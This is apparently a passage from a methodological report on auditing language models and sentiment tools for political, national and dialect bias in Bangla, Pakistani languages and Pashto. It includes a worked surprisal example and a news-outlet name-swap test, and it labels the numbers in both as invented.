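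Lia and colleagues then gave the articles to 28 language models. The best was right 74% of the time. Models were generally good at recognising criticism but poor at recognising neutral reports, and many labelled articles as government-leaning too often. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Who labelled the articles | Critical | Neutral | Government-leaning | Critical articles per government-leaning one |
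|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 95 | 72 | 33 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 105 | 63 | 32 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 111 | 45 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77 | 79 | 44 | 1.8 |

These three models were almost equally accurate, at 71% to 74%, but they would give an auditor very different pictures of the corpus. The auditor therefore needs a hand-labelled sample to correct their counts.

Some of the mistakes came from the conventions of Bangla journalism. Reports often attach phrases such as "Respected Minister" to a politician's name, which models misclassified as support. Models also tended to label an article as critical if it quoted the opposition at length, even when the reporter took no side.

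The annotators settled disagreements by looking again at the outlets' political affiliations, so some labels may partly reflect who published the article. This makes the labels less suitable for auditing whether an outlet's text is slanted. The meaning of "government-leaning" also changed when Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024, so an undated label would not show which government it refers to.

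### Sentiment tools and national vocabulary

Das and colleagues audited 13 Bengali sentiment tools, programs that score how positive a text is. They used pairs of sentences that were identical except for words associated with Bangladesh or India. For example, Bangladeshis usually write *pani* for "water", while Indian Bengalis usually write *jol*. The data contained 8,834 pairs of this kind and 13,528 pairs that named a nationality.

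Ten tools gave the Bangladeshi versions higher scores, two gave the Indian versions higher scores, and one showed no consistent preference. Das and colleagues counted a preference only if it was statistically significant in at least eight of ten separate parts of the data. But they combined the two kinds of pairs, so the result does not show how much of the preference came from dialect vocabulary and how much from country names.

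Everyday words in Bengali can signal religion as well as nationality. One tool scored a sentence about an elder sister at 0.99 with *apa*, the word Muslims use, and close to 0 with *didi*, the word Hindus use. An auditor who changes a word to signal dialect should check whether it also signals something else, such as religion.

Once the pairs exist, the approach takes little work because the auditor only has to run the tools on them. With thousands of pairs, the auditor should report the size of the average difference as well as its statistical significance.

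### Headlines in Pakistan's languages

The adapted Political Compass that Nadeem and colleagues used measures a model's political position but not how it frames issues. They therefore also had four models write news headlines for and against 11 topics, such as blasphemy laws and language policy. Each model wrote 1,000 headlines per side on every topic in each of five languages, including Pashto. GPT-3.5 sorted the headlines by the aspect they emphasised, such as morality or economics, and other programs rated the sentiment towards the people and institutions named in the headlines.

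The prompts specified a side, so the headlines cannot show which side a model prefers. The sentiment and name-finding tools were trained mainly on English and may miss local expressions.

Answers in Pashto were the closest to those in English on the compass. The paper contradicts itself about Sindhi. It describes a shift towards the authoritarian right in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi, but elsewhere calls Sindhi consistently libertarian left. The Pashto result could mean that Pashto text has similar politics to English text, or that models trained on little Pashto rely on what they learned from English. Comparing answers across languages, as researchers did with Chinese and English, cannot separate these explanations or reveal differences between dialects of Pashto.

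### A worked audit of a Pashto model

Suppose a team has trained a model on a corpus like PashtoCorp, in which four foreign broadcasters supply over a third of the documents. The team wants to know whether the model predicts Kandahari Pashto better than Peshawar Pashto. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team first needs pairs of Pashto sentences with the same meaning. Speakers from Kandahar write half of the originals and speakers from Peshawar write the other half, and each group rewrites the other's sentences in its own variety. This way, neither variety is always the translation, which might sound less natural. Other speakers check that the meanings match. The pairs must differ in words or grammar, because Pashto spelling hides some differences in pronunciation.

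The team then runs each sentence through the model and adds up the surprisal of its tokens:

total surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

| Pair | Kandahari tokens | Kandahari bits | Peshawari tokens | Peshawari bits | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 16 | 48 | +8 |
| 2 | 13 | 52 | 17 | 57 | +5 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | 10 | 35 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | 61 | 21 | 72 | +11 |
| 5 | 11 | 45 | 14 | 48 | +3 |
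| 6 | 15 | 58 | 15 | 54 | −4 |
| 7 | 10 | 39 | 13 | 45 | +6 |
| 8 | 12 | 47 | 16 | 56 | +9 |
| 9 | 12 | 50 | 14 | 52 | +2 |
| 10 | 11 | 42 | 14 | 49 | +7 |
| Total | 118 | 470 | 150 | 516 | +46 |

The Peshawari sentences average 4.6 more bits of surprisal than the Kandahari sentences. With Kandahari as the reference, tokenisation parity is 150/118, or 1.27, and information parity is 470/516, or 0.91.

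Perplexity per token would give the opposite result. It is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token:

Kandahari: 2^(470/118) ≈ 15.8

Peshawari: 2^(516/150) ≈ 10.9

Judged by average surprisal per token, the model seems to predict the Peshawari sentences better, because the tokenizer splits their less familiar spellings into more pieces. The later pieces of a word are often easy to predict from the first, which lowers the average. In the first pair, the Peshawari sentence averages 3 bits per token and the Kandahari one 4, yet the model assigns the Peshawari sentence as a whole a probability 256 times lower (2⁸). The team should therefore compare total surprisal.

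The team can check whether the difference could be due to chance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, as Das and colleagues did. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Here the negative differences are −1 (rank 1) and −4 (rank 4), so the sum is 5. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 2% of the time.

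Ten pairs are enough to show the method but not to measure the gap precisely. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 1.3 to 7.9 bits. With 300 pairs and the same spread, the interval would extend about half a bit on either side of the average. If rewriting a sentence takes five minutes and checking it takes two, 300 pairs would take about 35 hours of speakers' time.

A gap could have causes other than dialect. For example, the Peshawari writers may have chosen rarer words. To test for this, the team can have a second Kandahari speaker reword the Kandahari sentences. If the rewording also adds 4 or 5 bits, dialect is probably not the cause.

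Unsettled spelling can also inflate the gap. If people spell a dialect word in four equally common ways, even a model that predicts the word perfectly will divide the word's probability among them. Each spelling then has log₂ 4 = 2 more bits of surprisal than a single agreed spelling would. The team can reduce this problem by adding the probabilities of all accepted spellings.

Poorer prediction does not necessarily mean worse answers, so the team would also need to ask the model questions in both varieties, as in the Bengali study. The team could use the same pairs in a matched-guise test of how the model judges the writers.

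### Swapping the names of outlets

To check whether the model treats some news outlets as more reliable than others, the team can adapt the name-swapping test that Khan and colleagues used. The design resembles a classic hiring study that Das and colleagues describe, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés with similar qualifications but either white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

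For news, the team can take 100 articles from a foreign broadcaster and 100 from the state news agency, and remove anything in the text that identifies the source. The model then rates every article for trustworthiness from 1 to 5, once under each outlet's name. These average ratings are also invented:

| Who wrote the article | Broadcaster's name shown | State agency's name shown |
|---|---|---|
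| Broadcaster | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| State agency | 3.7 | 2.9 |

With the correct names, the broadcaster's articles score 1.2 points higher than the agency's (4.1 against 2.9). The swapped versions show that 0.8 of this comes from the name and 0.4 from the text. Each article has a rating under both names, so the team can use the same paired test as before. The team should also include a version with no name and one with an invented outlet, to see whether the broadcaster's name raises the score or the agency's name lowers it.

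If the outlets also write in different dialects, speakers can rewrite each article in the other dialect, and the model can rate all four combinations of name and dialect. This separates the effect of the name from that of the dialect, but rewriting articles takes much more work than swapping names.

A preference for a name is not necessarily unfair. If the state agency has to leave out criticism of the government, a reader might have good reason to trust it less. The test also cannot show whether the model has absorbed the broadcaster's slant, because a model could trust the broadcaster's name no more than others and still write about the Taliban as the broadcaster does. To check, the team would have to remove the names and examine what the model writes.
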